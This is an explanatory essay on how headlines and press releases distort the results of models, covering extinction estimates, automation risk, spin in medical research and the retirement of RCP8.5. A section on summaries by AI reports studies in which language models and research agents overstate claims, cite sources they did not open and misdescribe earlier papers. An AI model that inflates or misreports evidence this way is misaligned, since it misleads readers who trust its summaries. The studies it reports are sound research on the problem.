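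The million species did not come directly from the model either. Zimmer explains that Thomas applied the worst-case figure of 37% to a total of about 3.3 million species, which gives roughly 1.2 million. Nobody knows how many species exist. If there are 15 million, 37% is 5.6 million. If there are 3.3 million but only 15% are doomed, the number doomed is about 500,000. All these calculations also assume that the 1,103 species in the study are typical of the rest.

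Richard Ladle and colleagues at the University of Oxford surveyed the news coverage and reported in *Nature* that it was largely inaccurate. The usual mistake was to say that a million species would be extinct by 2050. The researchers feared that opponents of environmental policies would exploit such oversimplified claims. *Sexy environmentalists cry wolf* (2004), in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reports that the group also criticised charities for saying that a quarter of the world's species would be extinct by 2050. WWF-UK, one of those charities, called the criticism unfair and said it had to simplify the issue to reach the public.

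Hannah and Phillips (2004), in *Extinction-risk coverage is worth inaccuracies*, defended the coverage because it had raised awareness of an important issue, even if some details were wrong. They have a point, since most people would never have heard of the study otherwise. But the date matters, because if most of the species are still alive in 2050, people who remember the headlines will conclude that the scientists were wrong, even though the study's claim may have been right. The distinction between doomed and extinct species also matters for conservation, because people can still move a doomed species or restore its habitat.

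Some journalists kept the distinction. The Independent ran Connor's *Revealed* (2004) under a headline that warming "will cause extinction of a million species", but Connor begins the article by explaining that the species would "eventually die out" because of warming over the next 50 years. Another site reprinted the text as *Global Warming Will Kill Off One Million Species* (Connor, 2004). Science News' *Warming climate may slam many species* specified how much warming each result assumed, and RFE/RL pointed out that the study gave no specific time frame.

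Even an accurate headline would have reported a very uncertain result. In replies that *Nature* published later that year, some ecologists noted that the study's estimates ranged from 5.6% to 78.6% with all the uncertainties the team had examined, and that the choice of climate envelope model could widen this range further. Others thought the study might greatly underestimate the danger, because a species often consists of local populations, each adapted to its own climate.

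Ecologists still use the basic method. *Predicting extinctions with species distribution models*, a later review, examined 300 randomly chosen papers and found 134 that estimated how species' ranges would change with the climate. Of these, 74 also drew conclusions about extinction. Most of the extinction risk estimates in the IPCC's latest assessment come from such models. In 2024 the ecologist Mark Urban combined 485 studies and estimated that about 5% of species would be at risk of extinction with 2.7°C of warming, and about 30% with 5.4°C. Readers would learn very little from a headline that gave either percentage without the temperature.

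### Forty-seven per cent of jobs

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. Journalists and politicians have since repeated the number, often as a forecast of how many jobs will disappear.

Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations from a US government database. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 that they felt sure about and labelled each one as automatable or not. A job counted as automatable if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They then chose nine traits from the database that they thought would make a job hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. They used the 70 labelled jobs to train a statistical model to estimate, from these traits, the probability that each of the 702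 occupations was automatable. The estimate was 99% for telemarketers and 0.3% for recreational therapists.

Frey and Osborne classed occupations as high risk if their estimated probability of computerisation was above 70%. These occupations made up 47% of US employment. Another 19% of employment was in the middle category, from 30% to 70%, and 33% was at low risk.

This number differs from the model's estimate of the share of jobs that machines will be able to do. Suppose a country has three occupations with 100 workers each, and their probabilities of being automatable are 90%, 65% and 10%. A third of the workers are in the high-risk category, but the expected share in automatable occupations is the average of the three probabilities, 55%. If the middle occupation's probability rises from 65% to 71%, the high-risk share doubles to two thirds, while the expected share rises only to 57%.

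Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs machines would actually replace. That number would also depend on wages, equipment prices, regulation and political resistance, which they left out. They described high-risk jobs as ones that machines could potentially do after an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". That phrase and their suggestion that the probabilities could serve as a rough timeline encouraged people to read the result as a forecast.

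In September 2013, MIT Technology Review ran an accurate headline, "Report Suggests Nearly Half of U.S. Jobs Are Vulnerable to Computerization". By 2016 the website Big Think was reporting that "47% of jobs will vanish in the next 25 years". Big Think's headline presented vulnerable jobs as jobs that would disappear, and it changed the time frame from a decade or two to 25 years.

Also in 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn published a much lower estimate for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They objected that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability, but in the survey that Arntz and her colleagues used, only 24% of them could do their work with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Using the tasks that individual workers reported, they found that only 9% of American jobs had a risk above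 70%. In a follow-up paper, they showed that the same data gave 38% if they treated everyone in an occupation alike, so most of the difference came from that assumption.

Frey and Osborne reasonably objected that the new method also used workers' personal characteristics, such as their education, and that a machine can replace a taxi driver with a doctorate as easily as one without. Arntz and her colleagues also started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so both estimates depend on the same 70 labels. Both are estimates of what machines might be able to do, so a headline announcing the loss of 9% of jobs would make the same mistake as one announcing the loss of 47%.

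### The Iceberg Index

The same thing happened to *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), which measured how far the skills of AI systems overlap with those of American workers. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Oak Ridge National Laboratory and elsewhere, matched more than 13,000 AI tools with the skills used in 923 occupations. They counted a skill as automatable if a language model could use an existing tool to perform tasks that require it, and weighted skills by the wages employers pay for them. Automatable skills in computing and technology jobs accounted for 2.2% of all US wages. For administrative, financial and professional work, the figure was 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion.

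Fortune (2025) reported in its headline that AI "can already replace nearly 12%" of the US workforce, and Fast Company reported that 11% of jobs were about to disappear. But the index measures a percentage of wages, not jobs. Suppose a company pays ten people $50,000 each. If AI can perform skills worth 12% of each person's pay, the index is 12%, but AI can't do anyone's whole job, so the company might dismiss nobody. The index is also 12% if AI can do all of one employee's job and a fifth of another's, and in that case the company might dismiss one person.

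Project Iceberg's FAQ page, *The Iceberg Index*, explains that a score of 12% does not mean 12% of jobs. Chopra and colleagues state that the index does not predict job losses or how quickly companies will adopt AI. They compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which does not predict when an earthquake will happen. Fortune's article also explained that the index was not designed to forecast layoffs. An MIT Media Lab article describes the aim as measuring exposure earlier, not predicting job losses more precisely.

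Still, the researchers often write as if they were describing a coming event. They refer to an "automation surprise" and to states that will be vulnerable "when adoption accelerates". "If" would have fitted their disclaimers better than "when".

The headlines also treated an assumption as a finding. Chopra and colleagues assume that if AI can use a skill in one occupation, it can use it in others. They acknowledge that this makes the index an upper bound, but elsewhere they call it conservative because they counted only products already in use, not the most capable models. The index may therefore be too high or too low. The team tested the method against data on where people use the AI model Claude. They sorted the states into three groups by exposure and again by actual use, and 69% fell into the same group both times. About a third would have done so if exposure and use were unrelated.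 But that test used the index for computing and technology jobs, so it supports the 2.2% much better than the 11.7%.

Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (April 2026) covered different research from the same university. It reported that AI would change workers' jobs gradually, like a "rising tide", and was "not going to replace them en masse". Someone who saw only the headlines might think that MIT had reversed its findings in little more than four months, but two groups had measured different things. Axios' reassuring account is also a forecast about employment, which depends on what employers do as well as on how quickly AI improves.

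### How qualifiers disappear

In 1986 the rhetoric scholar Jeanne Fahnestock compared scientific papers with popular articles about the same research and found that the articles tended to remove qualifiers and make the claims more certain. She described the change using a scale of five types of statement from *Laboratory Life* (1979), a book by the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar about how scientists at a Californian laboratory turned tentative statements into facts. The town planner's model can illustrate the five types.

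| Type | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculation | Perhaps the town will nearly double in size. |
| 2 | A tentative claim that draws attention to the evidence | Past censuses suggest that the town may reach about 90,000 people. |
| 3 | A claim with its source attached | The planner calculates that the town will reach 90,568 people. |
| 4 | A plain statement of fact | The town will have 90,568 people in 30 years. |
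| 5 | Something so familiar that nobody states it | The council orders a water main for 90,568 people. |

One of Fahnestock's cases was a 1980 paper in *Science* by Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley. They found that among mathematically talented pupils, boys scored higher than girls on a test, and they favoured the hypothesis that boys had greater ability. Newsweek's headline was "Do Males Have a Math Gene?", although the researchers had not studied any genes.

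Fahnestock argues that qualifiers disappear, even when nobody intends to mislead, because scientists and journalists write for different purposes. Scientists have to persuade their colleagues that a result is valid, so they describe its weaknesses before somebody else does. Journalists have to show readers why the result matters, and doubts make it seem less important. She chose only a few examples, so her study can't show how often qualifiers disappear.

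Her scale also misses some changes that matter for models, because it measures only how certain a statement sounds. Headlines that the virus "may" have infected half of the UK count as cautious on the scale, even though they left out the Oxford model's key assumption. Readers could see that the claim was uncertain, but not what it depended on. A statement that includes its assumption can be exactly right without any hedging, as in "If the town grows by 2% a year, it will have 90,568 people in 30 years."

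### How often it happens

Critics complain about how headlines change models' claims more often than researchers measure it. In a 2012 analysis of US media coverage of climate projections, published when the models had become a political target, Karen Akerlof and her colleagues found that journalists seldom explained the models behind the projections. Readers who don't know what a climate model does are poorly equipped to judge either a frightening projection or a commentator who dismisses it.

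Other results are more encouraging. In 2013, James Painter of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found that nearly 80% of about 350 newspaper articles on climate science from six countries mentioned uncertainty in some form. In 2021, Lucy McAllister and her colleagues reported that about 90% of nearly 5,000 newspaper articles from five countries accurately represented the human contribution to global warming. But that contribution is an established fact, which is easier to report than a conditional projection. An article can also mention uncertainty in its text and leave it out of the headline.

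People who worked on British coverage of COVID-19 disagree about how good it was. Mark Woolhouse told Full Fact that he couldn't recall a single time when the media had not seized on the worst case. Fox, whose organisation had held more than 180 press briefings during the pandemic, called the work of specialist health and science reporters "exemplary" and thought that the public now understood modelling much better. Neither had counted how often coverage used the worst case, but both may be right, because Fox was praising the articles and agreed that headlines tended to use the biggest number.

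In 2006, the marine ecologist Boris Worm and his colleagues extended a trend in fishing records and projected that all the species people currently fish would have "collapsed" by 2048. They defined a collapse as a catch below 10% of the highest on record, which can happen while plenty of fish remain, for example if a government restricts fishing. National Geographic's headline was "Seafood May Be Gone by 2048, Study Says".

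*Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper* compares the wording of Worm's paper with that of its press release and of later papers that cited it. The projection was a small part of the original, but the press release gave it a subheading and an illustration. The later papers, written by scientists who had the original to check, mentioned 2048, or a phrase such as "mid-century", four times as often as the original had.

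## Who introduces the distortion?

The press release for Worm's fisheries paper highlighted the year 2048 before any journalist had written about the paper. A research finding usually passes through several people before it reaches the newspaper, which readers tend to blame for an exaggerated headline. Scientists write a paper and summarize it in an abstract. A press officer at their university or at the journal turns the paper into a press release, and a reporter turns the release into an article. Someone else often writes the headline, which readers may then share on social media without the article.

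To find out which of these people changed a claim, researchers have to compare each version of it with the one before. Counting distorted news stories is not enough. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention*, for example, found misleading presentation in 88% of 130 items from Google's health news, but did not determine whether the scientists or the journalists introduced it.

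### Abstracts

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a result look better than the data justify. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, looked for spin in 70 papers about clinical trials and in their press releases. They found it in the conclusions of 28 abstracts (40%). Most often, the conclusion did not mention that the treatment had shown no clear effect on the trial's main outcome.

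Press officers usually repeated spin that was already in the abstract. When an abstract contained spin, 93% of the press releases did too, compared with 17% when it did not. The researchers also found a news story for 41 of the trials, and 21 of those stories contained spin. The spin was already in the abstract in 17 of the 21 cases, first appeared in the press release in three, and first appeared in the news story in one. However, the sample is small, and the two people who looked for spin agreed only moderately before they settled their differences.

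Spin in abstracts is still common. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology*, found it in 35 of 66 abstracts. They chose trials without a significant main result, where scientists have the most to gain from spin. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer, mostly as optimistic words such as "encouraging" for results that were not significant. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, gathered 35 reports on spin, which covered observational studies and reviews as well as trials.

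Scientists can also make their abstracts less cautious without intending to. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedging words became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words stayed about as common. Chatbots may be removing qualifiers when scientists ask them to polish their prose, although a comparison of two periods can't show that this is the cause.

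### Press releases

The best-known study of the next step is *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). The researchers collected 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They compared each release and each story with the original paper, and counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did.

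| Exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A claim about people from research on animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

A typical causal exaggeration turns "people who drink more wine have higher cancer rates" into "wine increases cancer risk". The first statement could be true even if wine doesn't increase cancer risk, because people who drink more wine may differ from others in some other way that does.

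Sumner and colleagues report that the odds of an exaggerated causal claim in the news were 20 times higher when the press release contained one. The probability was 81% when the release contained such a claim and 18% when it didn't, which gives odds of 81 to 19 (about 4.3) and 18 to 82 (about 0.22). Exaggerated stories were therefore only four and a half times as common, and a headline that said "20 times more likely" would overstate the finding.

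Journalists still added some exaggeration. Based on the percentages and the number of stories, about 75 stories with exaggerated causal claims followed an exaggerated press release, and about 30 followed a release that matched the paper. Newsrooms therefore introduced the exaggeration in roughly three in ten of these stories.

Sumner and colleagues hold scientists, rather than press officers, mainly responsible for exaggeration in university press releases, because scientists usually help to draft a release and approve it before it goes out. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) makes the scientists' role less clear. It examined 534 releases from journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*. Scientists tend to have less say in these, yet only 23% exaggerated advice and 21% exaggerated causal claims. The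 researchers suspect that university releases exaggerate more because universities compete harder for attention than leading journals do. However, the two groups of releases covered different papers, so other differences may explain the gap.

Both studies treat the paper as accurate, so a press release that repeats spin from the abstract counts as faithful. The percentages therefore measure only the distortion that press offices added, and the total distortion between the evidence and the news is probably larger.

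Press offices may have improved since then. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, set out to repeat the first study with releases from 2014 and 2015. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases overstating a causal claim fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study had received wide publicity. The fall could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap. The link between releases and news remained strong.

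### An experiment with press releases

These studies have the same weakness as the research on wine. Some findings are tempting to exaggerate, so a press officer and a journalist who both read the paper might exaggerate it independently. Testing whether a release's wording affects the news requires an experiment that varies the wording.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. Shortly before an office sent out a release, the researchers assigned it at random to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation and "increases" for an experiment. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group received both suggestions,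 and the fourth received only a trivial one, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". The press offices could refuse the changes. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

The firmest evidence about cause comes from comparing the groups as the researchers assigned them, and the differences were small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested better wording and in 52% when they had not. The increase came from the group that received both the better wording and a suggested statement about cause and effect, where the figure was 62%. With the better wording alone it was 49%, slightly below the group with only a trivial change. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had suggested one and in 10% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

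The results are very different when Adams and colleagues sort the releases by their published wording. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories if the release's headline did, and in 32% if it did not. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of stories if the release contained one, and in under 1% otherwise. But this comparison does not use the random assignment, so it is another correlation.

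The two sets of results are more consistent than they seem. Many press officers had already become careful, and others refused the suggestions, so the two groups' releases were similar. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 40% of the releases for which the researchers had suggested one and in 17% of the rest. If a fifth of the resulting stories repeat such a statement, that gap of 23 percentage points should produce a difference of 23 × 0.2, or about 4.6 points, in the news. The trial found a difference of five points, which is consistent with the wording of releases changing the news, but it was not sensitive enough to rule out chance. A stronger reason to believe in the effect is that journalists are known to work from press releases, and that such statements almost never appeared in the news unless the release had included them.

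### Does caution cost coverage?

The evidence that journalists ignore cautious releases is poor, though a press officer might still exaggerate for that reason. In the 2014 study, 57% of releases with an exaggerated causal claim received coverage, compared with 50% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, although the margin of error allows for an advantage of up to 22 points. Among the journals' releases, 34% of those with exaggerated advice received coverage, compared with 53% of the others.

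Caveats do not seem to put journalists off either. When Sumner and colleagues combined releases from universities and journals, 63% of those with a caveat about a causal claim received coverage, compared with 47% of those without one. Caveats also appeared in 46% of news stories when the release had one and in 10% when it did not. Press officers may add caveats mainly to studies they already expect to attract attention, which would make caveats look more helpful than they are.

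The trial avoids that problem. Whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate wording, 55% of releases received coverage. For the statements about cause and effect, the figures were 53% with the suggestion and 56% without it. A small loss of coverage remains possible, particularly because the groups' releases were so similar, but nobody has found a loss large enough to justify leaving caveats out.

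### Reporters and headline writers

At many newspapers, the sub-editor who prepares an article for publication also writes its headline, and usually knows less about the research than the reporter. Fiona Fox of the Science Media Centre told Full Fact that sub-editors often come in after the science journalist has left, read the range in the article and "pick out the bigger number". That would explain why she praised the specialists' articles but not their headlines. Mark Jit, who studies vaccines at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said he had seen both very good and very bad reporting from different journalists at the same newspaper.

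The trial partly tests Fox's account, because Adams and colleagues assessed headlines separately from the first two sentences of each story. When the release matched the evidence, so did 67% of the opening sentences and 60% of the headlines. When the release didn't match, only 39% of the opening sentences and 32% of the headlines did. Headlines were therefore somewhat less accurate than opening sentences, but they depended on the release just as much. The comparison is rough because the researchers excluded the many headlines that made no causal claim. It also covers only causal wording, and nobody in these studies counted how often a sub-editor replaced a range with its highest number.

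Less is known about what happens after a news story is published, because the studies of press releases stop there. Fox says that people on social media share the headline rather than the full article, which would remove any qualifications the reporter had kept. That is plausible, but it is one experienced observer's impression.

### Summaries by AI

Many people now get their account of a paper from a chatbot instead of a journalist. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models tended to broaden the conclusions, for example by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. When several of the models summarised medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher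 than in summaries by medical experts, and asking models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common. Newer models have a similar problem. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that write research reports, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A language model judged between 22% and 93% of the main claims to be materially stronger than the cited sources justified, depending on the system and the set of questions, but a human reader agreed with only 62% of its warnings. The systems overstated claims partly because they often cited pages without opening them. Giving two of them the full documents, along with instructions to match claims to evidence, cut the share of overstated claims by more than half. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), systems wrongly described earlier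 papers as nearly answering a new research question in 34 of 43 cases, but rejected 31 of those 34 claims when they checked the papers separately.

### Do these findings apply to models?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns medical research. Adams and colleagues excluded simulations from their trial, and Sumner and colleagues excluded them from their analysis of causal claims. The percentages therefore don't measure how often press officers or journalists exaggerate a model's results.

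The link between releases and news probably also holds for modelling studies, because journalists have little time and a release gives them a summary and quotations they can use. Reporters also find it harder to check a simulation than to read the abstract of a medical trial. Adams and colleagues found similar patterns for experiments and observational studies, and concluded that journalists respond to how cautious a claim sounds rather than to the kind of study behind it. They expect the same to hold for other types of evidence, but nobody has confirmed this.

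A model's conditions may not survive as well as medical caveats do. A press officer can make a causal claim cautious by adding "may", which fits easily into a headline, but "may" does not tell readers what condition a model's result depends on, as the headlines about half of the UK being infected showed. Model results also often reach the public without an ordinary press release. The Oxford team gave its draft directly to journalists, and the figure of 85,000 deaths came from a government planning document.

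The gene drive headlines from November 2017 are a case in which we can follow a model's result from the scientists' first draft. Noble, Adlam and colleagues, in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, modelled what happens when a few animals with a gene drive join a wild population. In the simplest version of the model, the drive begins to spread if

f(1 + P) > 1

where P is the probability that the drive copies itself successfully, and f is how well animals with the drive survive and reproduce compared with wild ones. If the drive costs an animal 10% of its reproductive success, f is 0.9 and P has to exceed 0.11. In the laboratory, P had ranged from 0.37 to 0.99. Researchers had rarely measured f, but even at the lowest of those values of P, a drive could cost an animal about a quarter of its reproductive success and still spread. In simulations of 500 animals,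 releasing ten with the drive was nearly always enough.

That is a good argument that such a drive would be hard to contain, at least for the type they modelled, which alters a population without shrinking it. They left out local ecology, and they wrote that they could offer "only opinions" on how likely serious harm would be. Yet they wrote in the abstract of their first draft, posted online before peer review, that standard drives "should not be developed nor field tested" where the target species lives. The model alone can't support that recommendation, which also depends on how bad the spread would be and on what the drive might achieve.

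The scientists had therefore gone beyond the model before any journalist became involved. The New York Times headline then extended the warning to all gene drives. Science News explained in the text of *Current CRISPR gene drives are too strong for outdoor use, studies warn* that the prediction came from a computer simulation, but did not mention the simulation in the headline. Gizmodo wrote in its headline that engineering the natural world "Could Be a Disaster", while Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in the abstract of *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, published alongside the draft, wrote of exploring a risk and called for international discussion. Nautilus' *New model warns about CRISPR gene drives in the wild*, the Quanta article with the more careful headline, also quoted Noble on what "invasive" meant.

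At the National Academy of Sciences colloquium, Gould criticised both the researchers and the journalists. He said that the researchers had called for international discussions that had already been going on for nearly a decade, and that the journalists had amplified the alarm without checking with other sources.

Peer reviewers later had a similar complaint about *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*. Their main concern was that its "rather forceful message" was not really substantiated. The published abstract, which came out after the headlines about the first draft, drops the recommendation against testing. It states instead that field trials "could potentially result in unintended spread", and that such drives are best suited to purposes like preventing malaria, where the aim is to reach every wild population.

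## Is "it was only a model" a good reason to dismiss a result?

Exaggerating a claim can make it easier to dismiss later. When newspapers report a scenario as a forecast and it does not occur, the model seems to have failed, and readers may doubt results from similar models. In 2026 this happened with RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions that climate scientists had used for 15 years. After researchers replaced it, President Donald Trump announced that the United Nations had admitted its climate projections were wrong. RCP8.5 had faults, most of which critics had described years earlier, but they were not the ones Trump claimed.

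### What RCP8.5 assumed

A representative concentration pathway, or RCP, is a path of greenhouse gas concentrations up to 2100 that researchers enter into climate models. Researchers published four of them in 2011. The number in each name is the pathway's forcing, or extra heating, in 2100, measured in watts per square metre. RCP8.5 reaches 8.5, more than twice the 3.7 from a doubling of carbon dioxide. According to *Factcheck*, an article by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) for the climate news site Carbon Brief, the IPCC's best estimate for RCP8.5 in 2013 was 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C.

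*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes the world behind that number. The population reaches 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly and no government adopts a climate policy. The energy needed to produce a given amount of goods falls by only 0.5% a year, half the historical rate, so over a century it falls by 39% instead of 63%. Demand for energy almost triples, and since clean technology improves little, much of the extra energy comes from coal. Coal use grows "almost 10 fold" between 2000 and 2100. Critics usually speak of a fivefold increase, partly because they count from a later year, after coal use had risen by nearly half in the 2000s.

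According to *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011), the four RCPs came from a review of 324 published scenarios. The researchers wanted to cover the whole range, and they chose an even number so that none would be the obvious middle. RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policy. The researchers attached no likelihood to any of the four and wrote that the RCPs "should not be interpreted as forecasts".

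The 90th percentile compares RCP8.5 with other scenarios that modellers had published. Those scenarios were not a random sample of possible futures, so the figure does not mean that the world had a 10% chance of emissions that high. Even someone who read it as 10% would have to multiply that by the chance that governments would do nothing about the climate for a century.

### How it became "business as usual"

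Many research papers called RCP8.5 the "business as usual" scenario, which readers naturally take to mean the likely outcome if nobody makes a special effort. Riahi and colleagues, who developed the scenario, had themselves called it a "relatively conservative business as usual case", apparently meaning they had been cautious about technological progress. But it was one of many such cases, and some no-policy scenarios had emissions as low as those in RCP4.5.

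In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The choice of four pathways probably contributed, because RCP8.5 was the only one that clearly represented a world without climate policy, so researchers comparing action with inaction would naturally choose it. A reporter who read that something would happen by 2100 "under business as usual" had little reason to suspect that the scenario was near the top of the range. The mistake was already in the research papers, just as spin is often already in the abstracts of medical trials.

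It was also easier to make in 2011 than it would be now. Global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade, and clean energy was still expensive in most countries. Actual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, when their growth slowed. Over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

### The dispute over the label

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that a fivefold increase in coal use was "exceptionally unlikely" and questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters took the criticism to a wider audience in *Nature* in 2020. They complained that scientists, policymakers and the news media were presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and asked scientists to stop. They thought RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

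Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year, pointing out that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within about 1% of the scenario's total. Totals matter because warming depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted altogether, not on emissions in a particular year. Hausfather and Peters replied that emissions from fossil fuels had fallen below the scenario, and that the totals matched largely because estimates of emissions from land use were higher.

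Fifteen years is also too short for a good test. Suppose emissions grow by 1% a year in one scenario and by 2% in another. After 15 years, cumulative emissions differ by only 7%, but after 95 years, annual emissions are about two and a half times as high in the second scenario. A match over the early years is therefore little evidence that emissions will follow RCP8.5 to 2100, when the scenario depends on very heavy coal use.

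Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, goes further than Hausfather and Peters, arguing that RCP8.5 was never plausible because it would take five times the world's proven coal reserves. Readers debated this with him in the comments on Gavin Schmidt's RealClimate article *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026). Chris Smith, who helped to design the new scenarios, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010, but that what the world has done since then has made it implausible.

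They disagree partly because reserves can grow. Reserves are the known deposits that companies can extract with current technology at current prices, so a scenario can exceed them without being physically impossible. But a scenario that needs five times the proven reserves depends on a great deal of discovery and invention, yet Riahi and colleagues assumed that most technology in this scenario would improve slowly. Hausfather, Peters and Forster concede that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, even in 2011, although they think a doubling was.

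How much credit climate policy and clean technology deserve depends on whether RCP8.5, the high-emissions scenario, was business as usual. The new scenario for current policies gives about 1.7°C less warming in 2100 than RCP8.5 did, but counting all of that as progress assumes that RCP8.5 was business as usual. Hausfather, Peters and Forster estimate that only about 0.7°C is real progress, because the average no-policy scenario gave about 3.5°C and current policies lead to about 2.8°C.

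### The new scenarios

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which describes seven scenarios for the next round of climate model runs. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. They also dropped many of the lowest-emission paths because emissions had not fallen as those paths required.

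Hausfather ran the highest scenario from each generation through the same simple climate model. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, gives these results:

| Highest scenario | Published | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2000 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.1) |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2017 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| High | 2026 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |

An estimate from May, made before the final emissions data were available, also gave 3.3°C of warming for the new High scenario, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4°C. The lowest earlier scenario kept warming in 2100 to about 1.5°C, while warming in its replacement peaks at around 1.8°C and then falls to 1.6°C.

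Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment", give no probabilities, and accept that the future may lie outside their range of scenarios. Their High scenario assumes that governments abandon existing climate policies and that clean technology stops improving quickly, and they state that it is not business as usual. Their Medium scenario, which gives 2.9°C of warming, extends the policies of 2025, but they do not call it the most likely outcome either.

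All seven scenarios also leave out the damage that climate change would do to economies and ecosystems. The researchers omitted it because other scientists will use the results to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. They admit that the omission matters most for the High scenario, which they consider plausible only on the assumption that the warming does no damage.

### How Trump and the press reported the change

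Some news outlets credited the new scenarios to the wrong organisation before Trump mentioned them. On 5 May, Carbon Pulse attributed the decision to the IPCC in its headline, *UN climate panel scraps extreme scenarios* (2026). On 16 May, Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" and claimed that the UN's top climate committee had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

Right-leaning outlets repeated parts of this. The New York Post reported that the IPCC "had quietly adjusted" its scenarios, and The Australian wrote that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts". But Van Vuuren and colleagues had held public webinars and several rounds of review since 2023, and Yandell (2026), in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, notes that the revision was regularly scheduled.

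Among the other headlines Spratt (2026) collected, the New York Times's "Why scientists retired the dire climate scenario used for over a decade" is accurate. The Washington Post's "The climate apocalypse? Don't count on it" presented a change in assumptions about emissions as a forecast about the climate.

On 20 May the IPCC replied that it does not do research or run models, and that it owns neither the new scenarios nor the old ones. This is correct, but the confusion is understandable because the IPCC published its own set of scenarios in 2000, and RCP8.5 was developed from one of them. The IPCC then asked researchers to develop the next set instead of doing it itself.

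Trump returned to the subject on 23 November, claiming that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science, according to Raw Story's *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'* (2026). On 2 December, Yandell reported in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* (2026) that this had not happened and that Trump was probably distorting the new scenarios again.

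### Was RCP8.5 a failed forecast?

The IPCC projected that the world would probably warm by about 4.3°C if forcing followed RCP8.5. Nobody has withdrawn that claim, and the IPCC's next major report, in 2021, gave 4.4°C for the successor scenario. Emissions took a lower path, so the projection has not been tested directly. The lower path is not evidence against the climate models, just as the excess emissions in Hansen's Scenario B were not.

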